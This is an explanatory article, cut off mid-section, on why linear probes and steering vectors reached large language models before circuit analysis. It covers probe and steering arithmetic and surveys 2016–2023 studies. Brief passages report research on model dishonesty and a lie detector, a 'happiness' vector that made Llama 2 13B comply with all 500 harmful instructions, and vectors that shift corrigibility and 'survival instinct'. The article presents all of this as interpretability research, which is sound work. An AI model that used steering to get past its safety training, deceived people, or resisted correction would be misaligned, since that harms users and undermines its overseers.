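# Why probes and steering vectors reached large language models before circuit analysis

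## What are probes, steering vectors and circuits?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out. Interpretability researchers try to find those mechanisms by examining the numbers inside a network while it runs.

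Researchers developed two families of methods in parallel. In the first, they start from a concept, such as truth, and look for signs of it inside the model. The main tools are linear probes, which read the concept, and steering vectors, which change the model's behaviour. In the second, they start from the model's parts and work out how these combine into a circuit that produces a behaviour. By the end of 2023 researchers had used probes and steering vectors on models with 70 billion parameters, but with one notable exception, they applied circuit analysis only to much smaller models until about 2025. Explanations for the delay include the computing power and human labour required, access to the models, the mixing of concepts within neurons, and the possibility that a circuit is a bigger claim than a probe.

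### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. They work on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Given the sentence "The city of Toronto is in Canada," the model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

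Each layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. For example, a head working at the full stop can take information from the stream above "Toronto" and add it to the stream above the full stop. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a vector that can be added to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls the outputs of the non-linear function neurons. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

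Leaving aside normalisation, which rescales the vectors between steps, the effect of layer *l* at one position is

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the sum of the heads' outputs and m(l) is the output of the MLP block. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

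Every part contributes by addition, which matters for both families of method. It lets a researcher add a vector of their own, and also split the final score into one contribution per head and per MLP block.

Parameters are the entries of all these matrices, and they stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text.

### Linear probes

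A linear probe is a simple linear classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the idea as a way of studying what the individual layers of a network do. For the property of truth, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave models from Meta's Llama 2 family many sentences of the form "The city of Toronto is in Canada" (true) and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" (false). They recorded the residual stream above the closing punctuation mark, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Their simplest probe takes the average vector for the true sentences, μ⁺, and the average for the false ones, μ⁻, and subtracts:

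θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

To classify a new sentence, the probe takes its activation vector x, with the average activation of the data subtracted, and computes σ(θ·x), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the result is above one half, the probe labels the sentence "true". This doesn't require knowing what any head or neuron does.

A probe's weakness is that it will detect anything that separates the two sets of sentences. True sentences about cities are also probable sentences, so a probe might be detecting probability. Negation separates truth from probability, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still rates "France" as the likeliest country. In Llama 2 70B, truth and probability correlated at 0.85 for the plain city sentences and at −0.63 for the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on probable and improbable text with no factual content. These did worse than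 chance on some true/false datasets, so the truth probes were detecting something more than plausibility. That something may not be a single direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's finding that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations during use to change its behaviour. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, compute one from a single pair of prompts. They run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", record the activations at a chosen layer, and subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They multiply the difference by a strength coefficient and add it to the model's activations while it processes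 other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration of love. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes such methods as attractive because they leave the model's parameters unchanged, take little compute to apply, and usually need less data than fine-tuning (further training).

The truth direction θ can also serve as a steering vector. Researchers can scale it so that adding it gives the average false sentence the same probe score as the average true one. They can then add it while the model processes "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and ask the model whether the statement is true or false. If the model uses that direction, its answer should move towards "true".

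Marks and Tegmark made the test harder by learning the directions from sentences about cities and applying them to sentences about the meanings of Spanish words. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-averages direction scored 0.77, while a direction from logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe, scored 0.13. The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish sentences about equally well, so a direction that classifies accurately won't necessarily have a strong effect on the model's output.

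### Circuits

A circuit is a small set of model parts, with the connections between them, that carries out a given behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat the model as a graph whose nodes are parts such as heads and neurons and whose edges are the interactions between them. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for the behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, they replace the activation of every node outside it with that node's average over a set of reference sentences, then check whether the model still performs the task. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run alone in this way, reproduces the full model's behaviour.

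Much of the search relies on activation patching, which means replacing one part's activation with its value from another input to measure that part's causal effect. With the city sentences, researchers run the model on the Toronto version and store the activations, then run it on the Chicago version and swap in a stored activation at one layer and position. If the model's verdict shifts from "false" towards "true", the verdict depends on something represented at that spot. Marks and Tegmark did this in Llama 2 13B and found three groups of influential spots. One was over the city's name, one was over the end of the statement, and one was where the model produces its answer. They used the result to decide where to place their probes. The result identifies locations, but a circuit analysis would also have to explain what happens at each of them and how one leads to the next.

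Part of such an explanation exists. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two models, of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, complete factual sentences. Carried over to "The city of Toronto is in", their account has three steps:

1. MLP blocks in the early layers enrich the stream above "Toronto" with many facts about the city.
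2. Information about the relation, "is in", moves to the last position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching fact, "Canada", from the enriched stream.

When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

Explaining recall doesn't explain how a model registers that a sentence has the *wrong* country. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) works out one possible answer in a toy transformer with a single layer. The stream comes to hold the vector for the expected answer minus the vector for the answer actually given, alongside a similar pair of terms for the subject. When the sentence is true, the terms at least partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. Normalisation then turns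 the difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can read, and the paper proves that without normalisation no linear separation appears at that position. Ravfogel and colleagues still described the mechanism in real large models as unclear. Researchers could already read a truth direction from a 70-billion-parameter model in 2023, two years before this full account of how one might arise in a one-layer model.

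Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, comes closer to joining the two. In twelve open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, a small set of attention heads carries a "this statement is wrong" signal, both when the model assesses a bare claim and when a user presses it to agree with a mistake. Pandey traced the connections between heads in models of 2 and 14 billion parameters. Doing so at 70 billion would have taken too much computation, so there Pandey could measure only the heads' direct effects on the output. So "circuit" can mean anything from a list of important heads to a full wiring diagram. The nodes of a circuit also vary. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so later work replaced them with trained components that are easier to interpret.

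### Top-down and bottom-up

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) drew the sharpest contrast between the two families. Bottom-up work, which they identify with mechanistic interpretability, starts from neurons and circuits and builds upwards. Their own top-down approach to reading and controlling concepts starts from representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons, and sets the lower-level detail aside. To find how a model represents honesty, for example, they instruct it to be honest and then to be dishonest, collect the differences in its activations, and extract the main direction along which those differences vary. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.

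The contrast between circuits and directions comes from cognitive neuroscience. The "Sherringtonian" school, named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, explains thought by the connections between particular neurons. The "Hopfieldian" school, named after John Hopfield, explains it by patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, for example, a Sherringtonian follows the signal from neurons that respond to motion to neurons that add up the evidence. A Hopfieldian treats the joint activity of a population as a point in a space, with one axis for the strength of the motion and another for the monkey's choice, and explains the decision by the path the point takes. Circuit analysis follows the Sherringtonian approach, while truth directions fit the Hopfieldian one. The Center for AI Safety's plain-language summary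 of the research, *Representation Engineering*, compares the method to observing a brain with MRI scans.

Zou and colleagues argue that the first view has explained simple mechanisms well but struggled with complex ones, and they expect the same in neural networks. They also doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, because networks often keep working after whole layers are removed. But this resistance to damage can itself have a circuit-level explanation. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found "backup" attention heads that take over a job only when the heads that normally do it are knocked out. The resistance does make circuits harder to find.

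The two approaches also overlap more than their labels suggest. Sharkey and colleagues place both inside mechanistic interpretability, where bottom-up work finds roles for given components and top-down work finds components for given roles. Marks and Tegmark used patching before probing, and Pandey started with directions and then traced connections. Neuroscientists have questioned the split in their own field, in the 2023 CCN session *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*. The approaches still differ in their starting point. A top-down method needs a concept named in advance and examples of it, while a bottom-up method needs a behaviour and an inventory of parts.

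### What counts as reaching a large model

To say that a method "reached large models" can mean at least three things, and the answer changes with the yardstick.

Parameter count is the easiest to apply. A survey from early 2023, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), put the usual range at 100 million to 500 billion. Four sizes recur in the history of these methods:

| Size | Examples | Multiple of GPT-2 small |
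|---|---|---|
| 117 million | GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019) | 1 |
| 7 to 13 billion | the two smaller Llama 2 models (Meta, 2023) | about 60 to 110 |
| 70 billion | Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022); the largest Llama 2 | about 600 |
| around 1 trillion | the largest open models of 2026 | about 8,500 |

The number of components in a model grows more slowly than its parameter count. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models that Pandey examined have 5,120, about 36 times as many. Parameter counts can also be misleading for "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Mixtral, which Pandey also examined, uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters.

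A second measure is how close a model comes to the strongest models available, which changes over time. DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed the company's Gopher, a model four times its size, so it was near the front in 2022. In 2023, Zou and colleagues listed Llama 2's chat version alongside GPT-4 and Google's Bard as a state-of-the-art chatbot, which was generous because GPT-4 was clearly stronger. By 2026, a model of Llama 2's ability is far behind.

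Another yardstick is the share of the model's computation that a method explains, which has no agreed unit. A truth probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scores well on the first yardstick but close to nothing on this one, because it identifies a direction without explaining how the model computes it. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small scores poorly on the first yardstick and better on this one. It assigns jobs to 26 attention heads and explains how they complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". But it covers only one narrow task in a very small model, and it doesn't explain the MLP blocks, even though the model cannot do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer are knocked out.

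## Which large models had been probed and steered by the end of 2023?

By the end of 2023, researchers had trained probes on Llama 2 70B and published how well the probes worked. In the main studies of the period, however, every table of steering results comes from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. This difference is a little surprising, because the two techniques share most of their steps.

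### Building a probe

The first step is to collect texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Marks and Tegmark did this by filling a fixed sentence pattern from a list of cities. Zou and colleagues wrap each text in a question about the concept. For truthfulness, their prompt asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in an answer, gives the question and the answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". Accuracy fell sharply when they removed this wrapping from a task about which of two scenarios is happier.

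The researcher then runs the model on every text and saves the activation vector at one layer and one token. This is usually the last token, because attention can bring it information from all the earlier ones. Researchers don't know the best layer beforehand, so they generally try many and keep the one that does best on a few held-out examples.

What remains is to find a direction. Suppose a model's residual stream had two dimensions instead of thousands, and four sentences about cities gave these vectors:

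| | False sentence | True sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Little-known city | (1, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Famous city | (3, 3) | (7, 3) |

In this invented model, truth adds 4 to the first number, and fame adds 2 to both numbers. The average true vector is (6, 2) and the average false vector is (2, 2), so the difference-of-averages direction is θ = (4, 0). To score a sentence, we subtract the overall average, (4, 2), and take the dot product with θ. The true sentences score 4 and 12, and the false ones score −12 and −4. All four fall on the correct side of zero, but fame adds 8 to a sentence's score.

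Logistic regression gives a different direction. It fits the weights w to make the correct labels as probable as possible under σ(w·x). When a straight line can separate the classes, it converges to the line with the widest gap on either side, so here w points along (1, −1). Both true sentences now score 2 and both false ones −2, so fame no longer affects the score. This direction classifies the sentences better, but it is a less accurate picture of how this model stores truth, which lies entirely along the first axis.

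Marks and Tegmark describe exactly this weakness. Their remedy is to keep θ as the candidate truth direction. When they classify more sentences of the same kind as the training data, they correct for other features by computing

σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the two classes, a record of how the dimensions vary together while truth stays fixed. They prove that under mild assumptions the corrected direction Σ⁻¹θ agrees, on average, with the one from logistic regression.

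Zou and colleagues' method, linear artificial tomography, can find a direction without labels. They pair the texts, subtract one activation vector in each pair from the other, and rescale the differences to the same length. Principal component analysis then finds the axis v along which the differences vary most, and the score of a new text is v·x. If they pair each true sentence in the example with the false one about the same kind of city, every difference is (4, 0) or (−4, 0), depending on the order of subtraction, and the main axis is horizontal.

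But suppose random pairing puts the two true sentences together and the two false ones together. Both differences then lie along the diagonal (2, 2), and the method returns the direction for fame instead of truth. Zou and colleagues saw something similar. Because they used so few examples, a small fraction of runs picked up a superficial feature and did much worse than average. They also needed a few labels afterward to decide which end of the axis meant "true" and which layer to use.

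Properties that come in degrees, such as latitude, call for regression. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, put the saved activations into a matrix A, with one row per place name, and the known coordinates into a matrix Y. The probe's weights are

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

and its predictions are AW. The number λ penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers could do well just by memorising its training examples.

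### Turning a direction into a steering vector

Steering takes one more line of arithmetic. As *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) sets it out, the standard recipe is

x′ = x + αv

where x is the activation, v is the difference of averages and α is the strength. In the two-dimensional example, adding θ with α = 1 moves the false sentence about the little-known city from (1, 1) to (5, 1), exactly where its true counterpart sits. The logistic-regression direction, scaled to the same length, moves it to about (3.8, −1.8). That covers less of the distance along the truth axis and ends up somewhere no sentence would normally put the model.

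This may be why good classifiers can make poor steering vectors. Marks and Tegmark found this mismatch for truth, and Zou and colleagues found it for the pleasantness of scenarios. Zou's team compared five kinds of direction in a 13-billion-parameter model. The logistic regression direction classified best, but adding it changed the model's output little or not at all. The difference of averages did best overall across their tests.

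The most widely copied version of the recipe comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. (The first author then published as Rimsky, and other papers cite the work under that name.) Their texts are multiple-choice questions with the answer letter already filled in. One copy of each question ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other copy ends with the opposite letter. With p for a question, c⁺ and c⁻ for the two letters, and a(p, c) for the activation above the letter at the chosen layer, the vector is the average over all the questions:

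v = mean of [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

The two copies of the question differ by a single token, so subtracting their activations cancels out nearly everything else about the question. Turner and colleagues had used one pair of prompts, while Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds to reduce noise. They then added the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

To choose the layer, they tried every one with α set to 1 and −1 and measured how far the model's answers moved. The best was layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. The vector from layer 13 of the smaller model also worked when added at several earlier layers, but it lost most of its effect from about layer 17. They guess that by then the model has already used the information for further processing. One weakness of the sweep, which they acknowledge, is that activations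 grow from layer to layer, so the same α doesn't change them by the same proportion everywhere. The best layer might be different if α were set separately for each one.

Choosing the steering strength mostly means finding the strength at which the text degrades. In the example, α = 5 would move (1, 1) to (21, 1), far beyond any activation the later layers received in training. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made the writing worse, according to human readers and GPT-4, and used only a modest range of them.

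A fixed push also ignores what is already there. As *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* points out, the recipe takes no account of how much of the behaviour the model is already showing, so the same α can produce different results in different contexts. Zou and colleagues tried several ways round this. One is to push each activation further in whichever direction it already leans:

x′ = x + sign(x·v)v

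Another is to remove the concept altogether by subtracting the part of x that lies along v:

x′ = x − (x·v / ‖v‖²)v

They also computed a new vector for each input. They ran the input under two opposite instructions, such as to answer truthfully and to answer untruthfully, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. This "contrast vector" worked much better than a fixed one, but more than tripled the computation each time the model ran.

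### Probes: from image classifiers to Llama 2 70B

In 2016, Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers and found that the classes became easier to separate in deeper layers. Much of the later work on directions for concepts also used vision models.

Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in language models of up to 11 billion parameters, and did so without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs such as "Is the sky blue? Yes" and "Is the sky blue? No". If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of truth that the probe assigns to the two versions, the method looks for a direction that makes

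[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

as small as possible. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving one half to everything. The resulting probes often picked the right answer when the model's own output was wrong.

Later researchers had doubts about how well these probes generalise. Marks and Tegmark point to failures, especially in models that write text from left to right, as nearly all current ones do. Zou and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with their own method on DeBERTa, an older model that reads whole passages instead of writing. Their method averaged 82% over six datasets, and contrast-consistent search averaged 69%.

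Llama 2 came out in July 2023, and two papers had probed its largest version by October. Zou and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and compared three ways of choosing among the listed answers: take the answer the model finds most probable, ask the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale, or read the score from a probe. The percentages correct for Llama 2's chat versions were:

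| Model | Most probable answer | Model's own ratings | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 to 58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 to 54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 to 69.8 |

The ranges cover three different sets of training texts, some with as few as ten examples, including those used to choose the layer. Zou and colleagues conclude that larger models have better internal representations of truth, and that the low scores in the first column are largely due to dishonesty, meaning that the model gives answers that conflict with its own representation. The last column supports a readable truth direction at 70 billion parameters, but asking the model recovers much of the same information. The probe beat the model's own ratings by 7 to 11 points at 70 billion parameters and by hardly anything at 13 billion.

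Probes compare more favourably with ordinary prompting on some tests. Zou and colleagues gave a probe and a prompt the same examples, using the base version of Llama 2 70B. The probe scored 72.1% against the prompt's 52.4% on a reading-comprehension test and 79.9% against 67.3% on hard science questions, but did slightly worse on commonsense questions, at 75.1% against 78.5%. When the prompt included a user's random opinion about how truthful an answer was, the probe lost about 6 points on TruthfulQA, while the 70-billion-parameter model's own ratings lost 11.

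Zou and colleagues also built a simple lie detector on Vicuna-33B, a 33-billion-parameter chat model. For each token, it adds up dishonesty scores over 20 middle layers. It responded to outright lies, but also to passages where the model was only discussing a lie, such as one about whether a made-up exam grade would raise suspicion. That is a problem for using it on real conversations. They left a full evaluation to later work.

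Gurnee and Tegmark gave the most systematic account of how probing changes with model size. They built six datasets, each with about 20,000 to 40,000 entries: places in the world, the United States and New York City; historical figures with their years of death; books, songs and films with their release dates; and New York Times headlines with their publication dates. They fitted ridge regression probes at every layer of all three Llama 2 models and of smaller Pythia models. Their main measure was R², the share of the variation in the real coordinates or dates that a probe predicts for entries not used to fit it.

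For places in the world, the linear probe's R² was 0.881 at 7 billion parameters, 0.896 at 13 billion and 0.911 at 70 billion. For headlines, the scores were 0.564, 0.645 and 0.746. They were lowest for New York City, at 0.219, 0.237 and 0.359, which is unsurprising because that list includes individual schools and bridges. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network hardly improved the results. An earlier study of geography in language models had tested none larger than 345 million parameters and found the information "limited".

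A linear probe with this much data can supply some of the structure itself. If the model stored only which country each place is in, the probe could learn each country's latitude from the training data and still produce a fairly accurate map. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing gives 0.5. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe still put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the others, but at the wrong absolute position. The model therefore seems to store some geography beyond country labels, though the probe supplies the exact coordinates.

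Marks and Tegmark's paper also dates from October 2023, but as of that December it covered only two 13-billion-parameter models, one from each of the first two Llama generations. A later revision added the results for Llama 2 70B, including the correlations between truth and probability. In the 2023 version, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish translations with at least 92% accuracy. But the direction separating true from false city sentences was at right angles to the one for their negations, and the direction for "larger than" pointed almost exactly opposite to the one for "smaller than".

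The LessWrong forum post *how well do truth probes generalise* independently tested such claims on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. It combined eight ways of fitting a probe with 18 datasets and ten layers, for about 1,500 probes, and tried each on every dataset. From the middle layers onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy that a probe trained directly on the new dataset could reach. The best probe, a difference of averages, recovered 92.8%. On TruthfulQA, many of the probes did worse than simply prompting the model for well-judged probabilities. The revised experiments for *The Geometry of Truth*, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, found better generalisation in the larger models, according to a comment on the post by one of that paper's authors.

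### Steering: up to 13 billion parameters

Research on steering vectors for language models grew quickly in 2023. In June, Li, Patel and colleagues probed and steered models with 7 billion parameters in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head to find the heads that best predicted whether an answer was truthful. As the model wrote, they shifted those heads' outputs in the direction from their average for false answers to their average for true ones. This raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of the first Llama that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions.

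Turner and colleagues first steered a maze-solving network. In a series of blog posts, they described adding a "top-right vector" to its activations to make it head for the top right corner. Their paper on steering language models, which included the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, came out in August 2023. Panickssery and colleagues note that Turner and colleagues tested the method only on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and that it didn't work consistently across behaviours and prompts.

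The October paper by Zou and colleagues covered both reading and steering, and it's the clearest case of steering results stopping at a smaller model size. It reports TruthfulQA results for reading at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, but for steering only at 7 and 13 billion. Adding a fixed reading vector raised accuracy modestly, from 31.0% to 34.1% in the smaller model and from 35.9% to 42.4% in the larger. A variant of Turner and colleagues' method gained about 3 points in each. More elaborate methods gained more. The contrast vector reached 47.9% and 54.0%, and fine-tuning a small set of added weights to imitate its effect reached 42.3% and 47.5% with almost no extra computation in use.

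On other behaviours, plain vectors had large effects. Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model refused all of 500 harmful instructions. Adding a "happiness" vector made it comply with all of them, while adding a "sadness" vector made no difference. In Vicuna-13B, the same group used the version of steering that pushes an activation further the way it already leans, here along a harmfulness direction. This raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 16% to 83% under an automated attack that gets round the model's safety training, but lowered the share of harmless instructions the model followed from 98% to 92%.

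The largest model with measured results in the paper has 13 billion parameters. Some of the paper's examples of steered conversations don't come with a model size, so they may include a larger model.

Gurnee and Tegmark probed a 70-billion-parameter model, but they intervened on the 7-billion-parameter model and didn't steer with the probe directions. They looked for single neurons whose weights lined up with those directions, found one that tracked release dates, and fixed its activation at a range of values while the model completed sentences such as "… was written in 19". Changing this neuron's activation alone changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

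Marks and Tegmark steered both of their 13-billion-parameter models by adding the truth direction at the end of the statement in seven neighbouring layers. In the best case, subtracting the direction from true statements changed the older Llama's answer from "TRUE", with an average probability of 77%, to "FALSE", with 92%.

As a control, Marks and Tegmark also steered Llama 2 13B with the difference between its average activations on probable and improbable texts. This direction scored 0.68, where 1 is the full effect, compared with 0.77 for the truth direction from city sentences. They describe the effect of the probability directions as much smaller, which is fair for the logistic-regression versions (0.05 against 0.21) but not for the differences of averages. Adding negated sentences to the training data raised the truth direction's score from 0.77 to 0.85, so truth seems to have some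 effect beyond plausibility, though it is hard to say how much.

Panickssery and colleagues tested the widest range of behaviours, again in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The seven behaviours included refusal, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting changes by the developers). For each one, they measured the probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, across 50 test questions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the corrigibility vector raised this probability from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For "survival instinct", adding the vector raised the probability from 0.35 to 0.63, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.28. Average scores on a general-knowledge test stayed within about 6 percentage points of the unsteered model's, whichever vector they used.

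The steering was less consistent across the seven behaviours than the paper describes. In the same 13-billion-parameter model, adding the sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophantic answers, from 0.63 to 0.60. Effects on multiple-choice questions also didn't always carry over to open-ended answers. GPT-4's ratings of how much the 7-billion-parameter model refused in open-ended answers barely changed, from 4.60 with the refusal vector subtracted to 4.62 both without it and with it added. The ratings for corrigibility did change, from 2.30 with its vector subtracted to 2.82 without it and 4.70 with it added.

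### The gap between reading and steering

The dated record, with the largest model in each study's reported results, looks like this:

| Study | Date | Largest model read | Largest model steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alain and Bengio | 2016 | image classifiers | none |
| Burns and colleagues | December 2022 | 11 billion | none |
| Li and colleagues | June 2023 | 7 billion | 7 billion |
| Turner and colleagues | August 2023 | none | 1.5 billion |
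| Zou and colleagues | October 2023 | 70 billion | 13 billion |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | October 2023 | 70 billion | 7 billion (single neurons) |
| Marks and Tegmark | October 2023 | 13 billion | 13 billion |
| Panickssery and colleagues | December 2023 | 7 billion | 13 billion |

Probes had been used on models with 70 billion parameters by the end of 2023, but these studies don't show that steering vectors had.

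None of the papers explains why steering stopped at the model size it did, but the most likely reason is the amount of testing it requires. A probe needs one run of the model per text, after which researchers can fit as many directions as they like to the saved activations. A steering experiment needs new runs for every layer, strength and behaviour, and then a person or another model has to judge the results. Researchers who wanted to try many settings therefore had good reason to use a smaller model. Lack of access to the larger model can't have been the reason, at least for Zou and colleagues, who already had its activations. The arithmetic isn't a likely reason either, since adding a vector of 8,192 numbers is the same operation as adding one of 4,096.

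Later work filled this gap with the same method. For example, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and tested the refusal vector at every layer of each model.

Individuals also took up steering quickly. Before Zou and colleagues published their paper in October 2023, Panickssery had written three posts on the AI Alignment Forum about using steering vectors to change sycophancy and to look for weaknesses in a model's safety training. In January 2024, the programmer Theia Vogel released repeng, a free software package for making steering vectors, and demonstrated it on Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model.

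## How were circuits worked out, and in which models?

By the time researchers were using probes on models with 70 billion parameters, the best-studied circuits were still in GPT-2 small, a model about 600 times smaller. Researchers had worked out those circuits largely by hand, tracing one group of attention heads at a time.

### From image classifiers to two-layer transformers

The idea of circuits came from work on image models. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI argued that a network's features (directions in its activations that stand for something recognisable) are connected by its weights into circuits, which people can study rigorously. They also proposed that similar circuits form in different networks. They mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 7 million parameters. They found, for example, that image classifiers detect left-facing and right-facing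 dogs separately and then combine the results. A circuit that small is easy to test, because anyone who understands it should be able to predict what changing a weight will do.

Elhage and colleagues, a group at Anthropic that included Olah, carried this approach over to transformers in 2021. They started with the simplest ones they could, with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, partly because they had made much less progress in understanding MLP blocks. With one layer, and leaving out normalisation, the scores for the next token at position *i* split into separate paths:

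scores(i) = W_U W_E t(i) + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) · W_U W_h W_E t(j)

Here t(i) is the token at position *i*, W_E turns a token into a vector, and W_U turns a vector into scores. A_h(i, j) is how much head *h* attends from position *i* to position *j*, and W_h determines what the head copies. The first term is a table of which tokens tend to follow each token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The other terms show how each earlier token changes those scores.

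In two-layer models, where heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first, the group found induction heads. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the score of "sat". This depends on a first-layer head that copies information about each token to the next position, so a one-layer model can't do it. The position of "sat" then carries the information that "cat" came before. When "cat" appears again, the induction head attends to that position and copies "sat".

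### Attribution and patching

Multiplying out every path is no longer practical in a model with a dozen layers and MLP blocks, so researchers measure the effects of individual parts instead.

Logit attribution is the simplest measurement. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Because every part adds its output to the residual stream, the difference between two logits is a sum with one term per part:

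logit(Mary) − logit(John) = Σ_i (u_Mary − u_John) · h_i

where h_i is the output of part *i* at the last position, and u_Mary and u_John are the rows of the final matrix for the two names. If a head's output has a dot product of 3 with u_Mary and 1 with u_John, the head contributes 2 in favour of "Mary". Normalisation makes these figures approximate. They also cover only what each part adds to the final score directly, so a head that works by influencing later heads may score close to zero.

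Activation patching can detect such a head, but the result depends on the direction of the swap. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying an activation from a normal run into a run on a corrupted input tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the normal one tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If a later part of the model needs input from both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either input is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, and corrupting A alone doesn't break it.

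Patching one part at a time can therefore miss interactions. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much it misses for an idealised connection whose output is a cubic polynomial of the patched activations. With two activations, patching one at a time misses the 3 of the polynomial's 10 terms that contain both (30%). With five, it misses 71.4% of the terms.

Ordinary patching measures a part's total effect, since the change spreads through everything downstream. To isolate a direct effect, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. To measure how head *h* directly affects a later part *r*, they:

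1. run the model on the original sentence and on one with different names, and save the activations from both;
2. run the original again with the output of *h* taken from the changed sentence and every other head held at its original output, and record the new value at *r*;
3. run the original once more with only *r* set to that value, and measure the change in the model's answer.

The model recomputes its MLP blocks in the second step, so "direct" here means without passing through another attention head.

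### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues used these tools to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The task suits circuit analysis because it has a simple rule, which is to give the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For the changed sentences, the researchers used three unrelated names, so that no name repeated.

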